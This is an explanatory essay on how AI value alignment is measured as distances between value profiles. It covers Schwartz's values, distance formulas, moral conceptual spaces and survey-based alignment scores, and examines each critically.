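# Measuring value alignment as the distance between value representations

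## What does it mean to represent values as points in a space?

Value alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems behave in keeping with human values. To measure a system's alignment, researchers often represent its values as a list of numbers, do the same for a person or population, and calculate how close the two lists are. They borrowed this method from psychology and apply it mostly to language models, the programs behind chatbots. Each list is called a value profile. Written as a vector, a profile of four numbers is a point in a four-dimensional value space. An alignment score is any single number calculated from two such representations and interpreted as their degree of agreement.

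### Where a score of 90% comes from

Suppose a person and a language model each rate four values from 1 (unimportant) to 6 (very important). The person gives benevolence 6, security 5, self-direction 4 and power 2. The model rates them 5, 5, 5 and 2, in the same order. They differ by one point on two values and agree on the other two, so the average gap is half a point. That is 10% of the largest possible gap, five points, so someone might report that the two are "90% aligned".

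The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on choices that the percentage doesn't show. Somebody chose these four values and left out tradition, on which the two might have differed widely. The calculation also treats a point of benevolence as worth the same as a point of self-direction, and a 5 from the model as meaning the same as a 5 from the person. A pair would score 0% only if they were at opposite ends of the scale on every value, which hardly any two people would be, so ordinary pairs tend to get high scores. And the person rates benevolence well above self-direction while the model rates them equally, which could easily be the difference that matters when the person asks for advice.

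A percentage also needs a baseline. Hanel, Foad and Maio (2021), in *Attitudes and Values*, report that 80 to 94% of people across more than 70 countries attach similar importance to each of ten basic values. This statistic differs from the one above, and they stress that any large group still contains people with very different priorities. Still, if strangers on different continents agree this much on average, 90% may not be unusually high.

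Published scores involve even more decisions. In *ValueCompass*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) had people and five language models rate 56 values from −2 to 2 in 28 settings, each pairing a country with a situation such as healthcare. They averaged each model's answers over eight wordings of the question, rescaled all the ratings, and reduced each one to "agree" or "disagree". They then computed an F1 score, a measure of agreement between yes/no labels that runs from 0 to 1 and is more informative than plain accuracy when one label is much more common. The best model scored 0.529. Because reducing the ratings to two labels loses information, they also reported the average absolute gap, the measure used in the example above. The human reference, meaning the person or group they compared the models with, was small, with 112 completed forms across 28 settings, or four per setting. They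 also asked people whether an AI assistant should uphold each value, which is a different question from how much people value it in their own lives.

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's values are a distribution rather than a single point, because its answers shift between repeated queries. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and placed the results in one ten-dimensional space with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. A shift in the average accounted for about 92% of the squared distance between models and national populations, though, so a single point at the average captures most of a model's distance from people. It omits the spread, which for many models was narrower than in any country.

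### What counts as a value

Whether any of these decisions was a good one depends on what a value is, which alignment researchers seldom say. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 alignment papers and finds that 79% neither define nor describe values, while 90% treat them as measurable and 82% use preferences as a stand-in. The sample leans towards one style of research because it was drawn from papers citing four classic works on training models with human feedback. The researchers who read the papers also agreed only modestly on whether a given paper defines values (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, averaged 0.22). The 79% figure is therefore uncertain, but the lack of definitions is probably real.

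Psychologists use the word "value" more consistently. Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, lists five features on which the literature broadly agrees. Values are beliefs, they concern desirable end states or ways of behaving, they hold across situations, they guide how people choose and judge, and they are ranked by importance relative to one another. Security and independence are values by this definition, but thirst, which is a need, and a liking for blue ties are not.

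An attitude is narrower than a value. It is a like or dislike of something in particular, such as rollercoasters, and it can be negative, whereas people regard most values as good to some degree. A preference ranks one option above another, and the reason may be a value, a habit or a passing taste. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), people construct their preferences out of values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence about values but are not the same thing. The distinction matters in practice because developers commonly train models on human feedback, in which raters judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they like. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that this technique combines deep moral commitments and surface tastes into one reward signal.

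Unlike a moral principle, a value need not be about what is right or wrong. *What Kinds of Value Motives* gives the example of wealth, which a person may value for the pleasure it brings and not as a standard that anyone ought to meet. The standard list of human values includes power and hedonism, so a model that exactly matched a domineering person's value profile would also match that person's desire to dominate.

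### Schwartz's ten values and the circle

That standard list comes from Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He derived ten basic values from three requirements he believes every society faces: the biological needs of individuals, the need to coordinate with others, and the survival of groups. In 2012 he and his co-authors divided the same range of values into 19 narrower ones.

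| Higher-order group | Basic value | Central goal | Refined values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Stimulation |
| Shared with self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Hedonism |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by social standards | Achievement |
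| Self-enhancement | Power | Status, control of people and resources | Dominance; resources; face (bordering on security) |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability | Personal; societal |
| Conservation | Conformity | Restraint of what might upset others or break rules | Rules; interpersonal |
| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for inherited customs | Tradition; humility (bordering on self-transcendence) |
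| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | Welfare of people close to oneself | Caring; dependability |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

The theory's distinctive claim is that acting on one value helps or hinders acting on others. Someone pursuing personal success will often pass up chances to help, so achievement conflicts with benevolence. Someone who accepts inherited customs has less room for novelty, so tradition conflicts with stimulation. Benevolence and conformity are compatible, since both involve behaviour that one's close group approves of. Placing compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other arranges the ten in a ring, called the Schwartz circle. The ring follows the order of the table and closes with universalism next to self-direction, while conformity and tradition share one wedge.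 Openness to change lies opposite conservation, and self-enhancement lies opposite self-transcendence.

In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz cites samples from 67 nations in support of this arrangement. However, 83 of the 97 samples in the 1994 data consisted of schoolteachers or university students, and he limited his conclusions to literate cultures.

The borders between values are drawn for convenience. Schwartz compares the circle to the continuum of colours, which people can divide into as many named bands as they find useful. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) tested the division into 19 values with a 57-item questionnaire on 6,059 people in ten countries. The 19 values were statistically distinguishable, and their order round the circle largely matched the prediction. A footnote adds that the spacing may be unequal, so two values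 drawn exactly opposite each other need not be the ones that conflict most. The theory therefore doesn't support reading precise angles off the diagram.

In a value space, each point is a person or a model and each value is an axis, whereas on Schwartz's circle each point is a value. The axes of the space are at right angles, so distances don't reflect how close two values are on the circle. If a model moves one point from benevolence to universalism, a neighbouring value, its position changes exactly as much as if it had moved that point to power, on the opposite side of the circle. Under Schwartz's theory the shift to power is a much bigger change, but none of the usual distance formulas accounts for this.

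### Measuring closeness

Let $x$ and $y$ be two profiles with $n$ entries each, and let $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ be the averages of their entries. Psychologists describe a profile by its elevation (the average), its scatter (how widely the entries spread) and its shape (the pattern of highs and lows).

Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between the two points:

$$d(x,y)=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-y_i)^2}$$

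The distance between two points doesn't show why they differ, so a general habit of giving higher ratings can produce the same distance as a reversal of priorities.

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, seen from the zero point:

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2}}$$

It ignores length: doubling every number in one profile leaves the result unchanged.

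Profile correlation is the Pearson correlation between the two profiles:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation between two value profiles equals their cosine similarity after mean-centring, which means subtracting each profile's average from its entries. It ignores the profiles' average level (elevation) and spread (scatter), and compares only their shape, the pattern of higher and lower entries.

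Whether to discard elevation depends partly on how values are defined. If importance is relative, as in Schwartz's definition, a person who rates everything highly has mostly shown how they use the scale. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, follow this reasoning. They average each person's 57 answers into 19 scores and then centre them, so that a negative entry marks a value the person holds below their own average. The drawback is that someone who finds everything vital and someone who finds hardly anything vital can end up with the same profile.

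### Where the vectors come from

Questionnaires give the vectors that are easiest to interpret, because each axis has a name and both people and models can answer the same questions. The other two sources are more closely tied to how language models work internally.

A language model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple units joined by connections. Training changes the strengths of these connections, which are called weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first train the network on an enormous amount of data to produce a base model, then refine it in post-training. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow requests. Given a survey question, a base model may produce another question because it only continues text, while an instruction-tuned model usually answers, in a way its developers have shaped.

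An embedding is a vector, often with hundreds or thousands of entries, that a trained model assigns to a piece of text. Its axes have no labels, but texts with related meanings tend to get nearby vectors. An activation is the number that one unit inside the network outputs as it processes a text, and the activations of a whole layer also form a long vector. Researchers look for directions in these activations that are associated with a value, typically by contrasting texts that express the value with texts that do not. Such a direction is a steering vector if adding it to the activations pushes the model's output towards the value.

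These vectors represent different kinds of things. A questionnaire vector describes one respondent across many values. An embedding describes one passage. A steering vector describes one value inside one model, so the angle between two of them compares two values, such as power and achievement, and people have no position in that space. Mean-centring also has a different meaning for steering vectors. In questionnaire data, it adjusts for how each respondent uses the scale. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the average of twenty value vectors from each one, which removes what all the vectors have in common.

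A comparison with people must then test whether the values are arranged in the same pattern relative to one another in both systems. Questionnaire answers can be compared this way too. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) calculates its "Values Similarity score" by laying a map of the ten values drawn from model runs over one drawn from human answers and measuring the mismatch. In principle, a model could score very well while rating every value differently from people, which is not clear from the score's name alone.

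### Reliability and validity

How much a person values security is a construct, an abstract property that researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from things they can, such as questionnaire answers. The theory of psychological measurement developed in response to the risk that this inference is wrong.

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or equivalent measurements agree. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) describes three forms that apply to models: the same answer on another occasion, the same answer to a reworded prompt, and consistency among several items about one construct. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of what it is named after. A model that chose "somewhat like me" for every item would be perfectly reliable, but its security score would not show how much it values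 security.

Breadth and internal consistency can also conflict. Schwartz chose varied items for his early questionnaires to cover the full breadth of each value, and Schwartz and colleagues attribute the low internal consistency of some of those scales to that choice.

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) treats validity as an argument about what scores mean, supported by five kinds of evidence. For a security scale, one would ask whether the items cover the idea of security, whether respondents reach their answers in the way the test assumes, whether the answers relate to one another as the theory predicts, whether the scores correlate with other measures as they should, and what consequences follow from using the scores. The second kind of evidence is the main difficulty for language models. When a person agrees with "I worry about the future", the answer counts as a sign of anxiety because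 the person lives through time, persists from day to day and has a body that threats can harm. Nobody has established these things for current models, so the same answer from a model may be a sign of something else. Comparing a model's score with a person's also requires measurement invariance, which means that the instrument relates to the trait in the same way in both. Early results on reliability, a more basic requirement, were mixed. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) cites a study in which an anxiety questionnaire was acceptably reliable for six of twelve models.

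### Representing, expressing and acting on values

Validity depends on the claim a score has to support, and "the model is aligned with human values" can mean at least three things.

Representing values as points in a space can mean that a model's internal states distinguish human values and relate them to one another roughly as people do. Abootorabi and colleagues offer evidence of this. With the best method they tried, the similarities between steering vectors followed the Schwartz circle with a rank correlation of 0.51, where 1 would be a perfect match in order. But any system that can follow a novel about a ruthless politician needs some grasp of how power and benevolence conflict, so this evidence does not show which values the model itself favors.

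The 90% in the opening example is evidence only about expression, showing at most that the model's answers favour certain values. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2025) distinguish values that a model expresses unprompted from those it expresses under an instruction such as "You value Stimulation". They found that the internal directions for the two partly overlap, and that adding either kind to the activations changed the model's questionnaire scores. Representation and expression are therefore causally linked in the models they studied. Their work also means that an instruction can change the model's value profile without changing any weights, so an alignment score applies to a model together with its prompt.

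*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compares the values a model states with the actions it picks in matching scenarios, using the same agree/disagree cutoff and absolute difference as *ValueCompass*. Both the stated values and the chosen actions are answers to prompts, so the comparison tests whether the model's answers are consistent more than how it would act.

Even in people, the step from values to behavior is uncertain. Schwartz points out that those who value creativity are not necessarily creative. He also describes an experiment in which 90 participants chose how to split money with an unnamed member of their group. Among those who rated benevolence high and power low, 87% made the cooperative choice. For every other combination of ratings, including both values high, the rate was between 35% and 43%. Cooperation therefore depended on how the two values were combined, which a distance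 that adds up gaps one value at a time does not capture.

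## Can moral similarity be treated as a distance?

The value spaces described so far start from a list of named values and place each respondent at a point based on their ratings. Researchers can instead ask people how similar certain things are, then build a space in which the distances match the answers. Philosophers have done this with moral cases. Their work is relevant to alignment scores generally, because anyone who calculates a distance between values assumes that moral similarity behaves something like distance.

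### Conceptual spaces

The idea comes from Peter Gärdenfors, a cognitive scientist at Lund University. His *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation* (2004) describes a conceptual space as a set of "quality dimensions", many of which derive from perception. The stock example is colour, whose dimensions are hue, chroma (roughly, intensity) and lightness. Each shade is a point in the space, and the closer two shades are, the more alike they look. The concept "blue" is a region of the space.

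Regions form around prototypes, which are typical examples. Verheyen and Peterson (2020) explain in *Can we Use Conceptual Spaces to Model Moral Principles?* that a child can classify a penguin as a bird without a definition of "bird", because the penguin seems more like crows and other typical birds than like typical fish. Assigning every point to its nearest prototype divides the space into cells, just as sending each child to the nearest school would divide a town into catchment areas. The result is a Voronoi tessellation.

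### Peterson's moral map

Martin Peterson, a philosopher at Texas A&M University, applied this idea to ethics, which Gärdenfors had not discussed. Each point in Peterson's space is a case, which is a short description of a situation that calls for a moral decision, such as whether China is right to censor the internet.

Peterson (2017) sets out the method in *Moralens geometri* ("The Geometry of Morality"). He had 583 students rate how morally alike ten cases about technology were, two at a time, on a scale from 0 (fully alike) to 7 (not alike at all). Each student judged only some of the pairs, so each pair's average rating came from 30 to 52 people. The averages form a table with one number for each pair of cases, like the mileage chart in a road atlas.

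Multidimensional scaling turns the table into a map. Software moves the ten points around until the distances between them match the table as nearly as possible. Peterson compares this to measuring the distances between ten cities along the curved surface of the Earth and then drawing them on flat paper. Some distortion is unavoidable, and the technique keeps it small. If $s_{ij}$ is the judged similarity of cases $i$ and $j$, $d_{ij}$ their distance on the map, and $f$ a linear rescaling that turns similarities into dissimilarities, the usual measure of the remaining distortion is

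$$\text{stress}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i<j}\left(f(s_{ij})-d_{ij}\right)^2}{\sum_{i<j}d_{ij}^2}}$$

A stress of zero means that the map reproduces the rescaled judgements exactly.

Knowing how similar cases are isn't enough to decide what anyone should do, so Peterson adds paradigm cases, in which it is clear which moral principle applies. He uses five principles for technology: cost-benefit, precaution, sustainability, autonomy and fairness. His clearest paradigm is the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which went ahead despite warnings about leaks; 89.5% of the students applied the precautionary principle to it. A researcher can pick the paradigms beforehand, or calculate each one afterwards as the average position of the cases to which most people applied that principle. Each paradigm's principle then covers every case closer to it than to any other paradigm, a region called a Voronoi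 cell.

Peterson calculated the paradigms afterwards and found that all but two cases fell in the cell of the principle most students had chosen for them. The exceptions were two precautionary cases, which fell in the sustainability and fairness cells. This result is less impressive than it sounds because he had placed the paradigms at the average positions of those same cases. He also allows a principle to have several paradigms. The cells can then overlap, and he holds that an act in the overlap is both right and wrong to some degree.

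Peterson later recommended the method for autonomous machines. A common proposal is to give a machine a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome so that the machine can choose the action with the best expected result. Nobody knows how to write such a function for morality, and Peterson points out that some moral views, including any that rank one option infinitely above another, can't be represented by a function whose values are ordinary numbers. His method needs paradigm cases and similarity judgements, so a programmer doesn't have to assign utilities in advance.

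I think the saving is only partial, because the map selects a principle and not an action.

The cost-benefit principle permits an intervention only if its net benefits exceed those of every alternative, so a machine that assigns a case to this principle still has to put numbers on the benefits and costs. Brendan Shea (2019), in a review of Peterson's book *The Ethics of Technology*, found that the need to weigh competing considerations kept returning in new forms, such as disagreement about which paradigm a case most resembles. He doubted that a computer could apply the method mechanically.

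To turn distances between cases into an alignment score, a researcher could have a model and a group of people judge the same pairs, then measure how closely the two tables of judgments match, or how often both put a case in the same cell. Any such score requires a stable human map for comparison. Peterson and Gärdenfors turned to the measurement of alignment in 2023, in *How to Measure Value Alignment in AI*.

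### How far people share the map

Verheyen and Peterson looked for such a map among 475 students on an engineering ethics course. They dropped 83 who failed an attention check, had not understood the instructions or admitted making too little effort, which left 392. Each student read ten cases, two written for each of the five principles, and rated the similarity of all 45 pairs on a seven-point scale. Each also chose the principle that should apply to each case, with "none of these" as an option. Of the 392 students, 173 chose principles before rating similarity, and the other 219 rated similarity before seeing the principles.

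The two groups produced similar maps. In three dimensions, the two cases for each principle sat close together, but in two dimensions the autonomy and fairness cases overlapped. Stress was 0.088 for both groups in three dimensions, against an average of 0.140 for tables of random numbers. This was just under the conventional cutoff of 0.092, which is three standard deviations below that average. The result was clearer when Verheyen and Peterson compared the maps with ones made from shuffled versions of the students' own ratings (p < 0.001), so chance is a poor explanation of the pattern in the averages.

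Individual students agreed much less. The correlation between two students' ratings averaged only 0.29 in one group and 0.23 in the other, yet the reliability of the group averages was 0.99. The Spearman-Brown formula shows how both can be true. If $r$ is the average correlation between two people, the reliability of an average over $k$ people is

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

With $r=0.29$ and $k=173$, this comes to 0.99. Verheyen and Peterson argue that the high figure isn't just a product of the large sample, because random subsets of 17 students still gave 0.88. But the formula predicts about 0.87 for 17 people who agree this weakly. Another class of the same kind would probably produce the same average, but the students didn't necessarily see the cases alike, and only 9% matched the intended principle on all ten. A model could therefore reproduce the average map very closely and still disagree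 with most of the students.

The map is also more trustworthy over short distances than long ones. When Verheyen and Peterson kept only one case per principle, most of the resulting maps did no better than shuffled data. They conclude that the structure comes mainly from the closeness of the two cases written for each principle. The long distances probably still carry some information, because the test had little data (five cases yield only ten pairs) and a separate map built from the students' choices of principle had a similar overall layout. But the data are much better evidence that two cases both concern fairness than that fairness is twice as far from precaution as from autonomy.

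### Similar in what respect?

Kristin Shrader-Frechette, in her review of *The Ethics of Technology*, objects to the question the students had to answer. Following the philosopher Nelson Goodman, she argues that it is incoherent to ask how similar two cases are without specifying in what respect. One person may compare them for fairness and another for the risk of catastrophe. Their ratings would share a label but "no common concept", and averaging them would be unjustified. Gert-Jan Lokhorst (2018), in the review *Martin Peterson*, makes the same point with a long list of virtues, from acceptance to zeal, and cases might be compared by any of them.

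The student data partly resolve this. If each student had used an unrelated standard, the averages would have shown little structure and the two groups' maps would have differed. Peterson also reports that 240 philosophers gave nearly the same similarity judgements as his earlier students. Verheyen and Peterson fitted a model in which all students share the group's map, but each has their own weights that stretch or shrink its axes. This is one way to represent people who care about the same aspects to different degrees. A student whose ratings were unrelated to the shared map would have had weights near zero, and no student did.

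A stable average can still hide disagreement. If half of a class rates a pair of cases 1 because they differ in fairness, and the other half rates it 7 because both risk catastrophe, the average is 4 every time, even though no student would rate the pair 4. *Interpretation as Linear Transformation* further develops the idea that people may judge by their own private standards.

In that 2025 paper, each agent has its own value space with its own dimensions, and the length of a vector represents how much a concept matters to the agent. If people also have separate value spaces, the distance between one person's vector and another's has no meaning without a way to translate between their spaces. The separate spaces are an assumption of the model, but the student data don't rule them out.

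The wording of the cases may also explain some of the clustering. Shrader-Frechette objects that Peterson's short descriptions include facts relevant to one principle and leave out the rest. His greenhouse-gas case, for example, omits who profits from emissions and who suffers, so it is unsurprising that most respondents chose sustainability. Verheyen and Peterson varied the subject matter, pairing Chinese internet censorship with a Texan dispute over fracking, and told students to ignore accidental resemblances. But students could have matched the fracking case to the autonomy principle by wording alone, because the case is about restricting property owners' "independence, self-governance and freedom" and the principle forbids reducing people's "independence, self-governance or freedom".

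Lokhorst also asks why there should be five principles, and why these five. A Voronoi tessellation works with any number of paradigms, so four or six principles would divide the space just as neatly. He wonders why Peterson left out maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and why he didn't use a statistical technique such as factor analysis to discover which principles matter. The student data can't settle this, because the researchers wrote or selected two cases for each principle. A competent choice of cases would produce five clusters whether or not morality divides that way. This also explains why "none of these" answers were rare, at most 4%. A fair test would need cases collected without any principles in mind. The paradigms are also open to dispute. Shea notes that only 41% of the professional philosophers in Peterson's research applied the sustainability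 principle to a climate case that Peterson treats as a paradigm of it.

### The axioms of distance

In mathematics, a distance, or metric, has to satisfy three axioms for any items $a$, $b$ and $c$:

- Zero self-distance: $d(a,a)=0$, and two different items are always more than zero apart.
- Symmetry: $d(a,b)=d(b,a)$.
- The triangle inequality: $d(a,c)\le d(a,b)+d(b,c)$, so a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

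The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in *Features of Similarity* (1977) that human judgements of similarity are hard to reconcile with all three axioms of distance. People would rather say that North Korea is like China than that China is like North Korea, which conflicts with symmetry. Jamaica is like Cuba, and Cuba was like Russia, but Jamaica and Russia had hardly anything in common, which is hard to square with the triangle inequality. The first pair is alike in geography and the second in politics, so this is another form of Shrader-Frechette's worry. A distance also puts everything at zero distance from itself, yet people recognise some identical pairs as identical more readily than others. Tversky proposed that people compare lists of features, weighing what two things share against what is distinctive of each.

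Verheyen and Peterson mention feature-based models as an alternative to a geometric space, but their study could not show which is better. Students saw each pair once and never compared a case with itself, so the design assumed symmetry and zero self-distance without testing them. It didn't test the triangle inequality either. The scaling method can add the same constant to every dissimilarity, and a large enough constant removes any violation of the inequality.

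Peterson's earlier table contains one violation of the triangle inequality. Cases 5 and 7 are 0.9 apart and cases 5 and 8 are 2.5 apart, so cases 7 and 8 should be at most 3.4 apart, but the table gives 4.4. This is weak evidence, because different students judged different pairs. Cases 5 and 7 also have almost the same distances to every other case for which the table gives both figures, which suggests that the 2.5 is a fluke or a misprint. Peterson says that using Euclidean distance is not a self-evident assumption. Whether moral judgements in particular break the axioms remains largely untested.

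### Which axioms an alignment score needs

An alignment score can do without some of these properties, depending on its use. But it needs a fixed value for perfect agreement, because a model whose values exactly match a person's should get the best possible score. A model's answers vary, so two measurements of the same model will usually differ, and a gap between model and person means little unless it is clearly larger than that difference. Cosine similarity violates the second half of the axiom, that different items never have zero distance, because it ignores vector length.

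The triangle inequality matters when someone uses two known distances to set a limit on a third. For example, a developer may know that a new model is close to an old one and that the old one is close to people. With Euclidean distance, the new model can be no further from people than the sum of those two distances. With the common measure "one minus the cosine", it can be further. A profile that values benevolence and security equally is 0.29 from a profile that values only benevolence and 0.29 from one that values only security, but those two are 1 apart, well over the 0.59 that the triangle inequality would allow. This doesn't matter if the aim is just to rank models by closeness to one human reference.

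Symmetry is the hardest axiom to accept for moral comparisons. Telling someone that their white lie is like perjury accuses them, while telling them that their perjury is like a white lie excuses them. Direction also matters when comparing a person's values with an assistant's. Suppose the person rates power 2 out of 6, the assistant rates it 5, and they agree on everything else. Every formula introduced so far gives the same score if the two ratings are swapped, but most people would be more worried by the assistant that rates power 5. A symmetric score is adequate for measuring how much two sets of values resemble each other. To judge whether the assistant is fit to act for the person, a researcher needs a score that treats the assistant's excess of a value differently from its lack of one.

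## How are survey answers turned into an alignment score?

Most alignment scores begin with a survey, because thousands of people have already answered the questions and a language model can answer them too. Researchers produce the score in six steps: they choose the questions, put them to the model, turn its replies into numbers, pick the people to compare it with, compute a distance, and convert that distance into a measure of agreement. The choices made at each step can change the result, so two careful teams can give the same model very different scores.

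### From questions to numbers

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compares ten commercial models with the 50,116 people who took part in the 2023–24 round of the European Social Survey, which covered 29 European countries and Israel. It uses all 47 of the survey's questions on values and opinions that weren't specific to one country. Twenty-one form a short version of Schwartz's questionnaire, and the rest cover topics such as trust, climate change and gender equality.

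This selection affected the findings. On the full set of items, a person's country alone explained 7% to 28% of the variation in how closely people agreed with a given model. For six of the ten models, it explained much less on the 21 Schwartz items. Whether models seem to favour some nations therefore depends partly on whether "values" includes opinions about policy.

The next step is to prompt the model. Wightman and colleagues asked each question 20 times, in English, with the survey's own wording and scale. A different prompt can produce a very different answer. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked an Anthropic model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, and it chose "morally unacceptable" 0.8% of the time. When they asked how someone from Russia would respond, the figure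 rose to 73.9%, although only about 31% of Russians had given that answer. Translating the survey questions into Russian had much less effect, and the model's answers stayed closer to Americans' than to Russians'.

There are two common ways to turn replies into numbers. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, so researchers can read the probabilities of the answer letters A, B, C and so on. They can also have the model answer many times and count the results. Wightman and colleagues used the second method. They extracted the answers with a simple program, which was correct in 97.6% of the 127 replies they checked by hand, and kept each model's most common answer to each question.

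That last decision hides how much some models' answers varied. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer all 20 times on 77% of the questions, but DeepSeek V4 did so on only 15%. DeepSeek V4 scored 0.608 on a scale from 0 to 1. Redrawing the survey respondents at random gave a 95% interval only about 0.001 wide, but redrawing the model's own answers as well widened it to 0.594 to 0.650.

Mistral Large refused to answer or gave an invalid answer 0.8% of the time, compared with 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. To compare all ten models on the same questions, the researchers dropped eight items that at least one model never answered, mostly on controversial topics or particular institutions. This lowered GPT-5.5's score from 0.607 to 0.581 and slightly raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

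The human reference can be a set of individuals or a pooled group. Wightman and colleagues compared each model with each person and averaged afterwards, while Durmus and colleagues pooled each country's answers first. The order matters even when the people and the answers are the same, as an example below shows. (Whose values a model ought to match is a separate question.)

### Agreement item by item

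The simplest family of scores compares answers one question at a time. If person $p$ and model $m$ give answers $a_{p,q}$ and $a_{m,q}$ to question $q$, Wightman and colleagues compute

$$A_{p,m}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{q=1}^{n}\left(1-\frac{|a_{p,q}-a_{m,q}|}{R_q}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of questions and $R_q$ puts scales of different lengths on the same footing. The average over all respondents ranged from 0.581 for GPT-5.5 to 0.745 for Claude Opus 4.7. The paper describes $R_q$ in one place as the number of possible answers and in another as the range of the scale. On a five-point scale these are 5 and 4, so completely opposite answers would score 0.2 under the first reading and 0 under the second.

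Shen and colleagues used the same kind of gap in *ValueCompass*. With $l_{ik}$ for a model's rescaled rating of value $k$ in setting $i$ and $h_{ik}$ for the average human rating, their distance is $D_{ik}=|l_{ik}-h_{ik}|$, which they average over countries or topics. Adding up absolute gaps in this way gives what mathematicians call the L1 or Manhattan distance. Their headline "alignment rate", though, is the F1 score for the labels "agree" and "disagree":

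| Country | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemma 2 9B | o3-mini | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.624 | 0.508 | 0.552 | 0.448 | 0.420 |
| Canada | 0.468 | 0.649 | 0.558 | 0.523 | 0.538 |
| France | 0.624 | 0.499 | 0.495 | 0.408 | 0.386 |
| Germany | 0.685 | 0.590 | 0.611 | 0.507 | 0.409 |
| India | 0.255 | 0.303 | 0.345 | 0.304 | 0.235 |
| UK | 0.543 | 0.612 | 0.646 | 0.654 | 0.482 |
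| US | 0.504 | 0.451 | 0.351 | 0.403 | 0.367 |
| Average | 0.529 | 0.516 | 0.508 | 0.464 | 0.405 |

These figures look poor, but F1 is easy to misread. It concentrates on one of the two labels. If $b$ is the number of values to which both sides give that label, and $d$ the number on which they differ, then

$$F_1=\frac{2b}{2b+d}$$

Suppose people reject 6 of the 56 values and a model rejects 14, including 4 of those 6. People and the model then give the same label to 44 values, or 79%. F1 is 0.40 for rejections, where $b=4$ and $d=12$, and 0.87 for endorsements, where $b=40$ and $d$ is still 12.

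Shen and colleagues coded "agree" as 0 and "disagree" as 1, and software normally computes F1 for the label coded 1. Their rates therefore probably measure how closely the values that models reject match the values that people reject. People endorsed most of the values, so the rates may depend on a few rejections. On the same data, the other measure makes models look closer to people. In Germany, most of DeepSeek-R1's gaps from people were under a tenth of the scale, which the method in the opening example would report as roughly 90% agreement. India ranked last with every model, which is worth following up, but this result depends on only 16 Indian respondents.

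In *Measuring Human-AI Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, Norhashim and Hahn (2024) compared a model with written norms rather than with survey respondents. They used Moral Stories, a collection of 12,000 short scenarios written by crowdworkers. Each scenario has a norm, such as "It's kind to wait for people", an action that follows it and an action that breaks it. They showed GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, both actions without the norm and asked whether the first was more moral. They repeated every prompt 100 times.

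GPT-3.5's answers matched the norm all 100 times in 69.1% of the scenarios, and between 95 and 99 times in another 12.7%. Norhashim and Hahn chose 95 as the cut-off, so they added these percentages to get an alignment score of 81.8%. With the same 1.2 million replies, requiring all 100 answers to match would have given a score of 69.1%, and requiring a simple majority would have given 89.1%.

A classifier also sorted the norms by value, but it could not place 39% of them. Norms about hedonism scored lowest, at 51.8%, and norms about not upsetting others scored highest, at 89.4%. The hedonism score may be low because the question asked what is "more moral". For example, GPT-3.5 failed the norm "It's good to surprise people for their birthdays" in all 100 trials, but someone who likes surprises could still deny that they are "more moral".

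### Distance between distributions

The second family of scores compares the share of people who choose each option with the probability that the model chooses it. Unlike comparisons of single answers, these scores reflect how opinions differ within a population.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, did this for nine early models, using 1,498 questions from polls by the Pew Research Center and the answers of 60 American demographic groups. Their measure is the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to turn one distribution into the other, where effort is the share of answers moved times the number of steps they move. For $N$ options in order, let $F(k)$ be the share of answers at option $k$ or below. Then

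$$W=\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}|F_1(k)-F_2(k)|,\qquad \text{score}=1-\frac{W}{N-1}$$

The alignment score is an average over questions, with refusals treated separately. This distance was chosen because the order of the options matters. If every respondent answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer than one that answers "not at all", but many standard measures treat both as equally wrong.

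The Jensen-Shannon distance is one of those measures. It compares each distribution with the average of the two. If $P$ and $Q$ give options the shares $p_i$ and $q_i$, and $M$ is their average, then

$$JS=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}}$$

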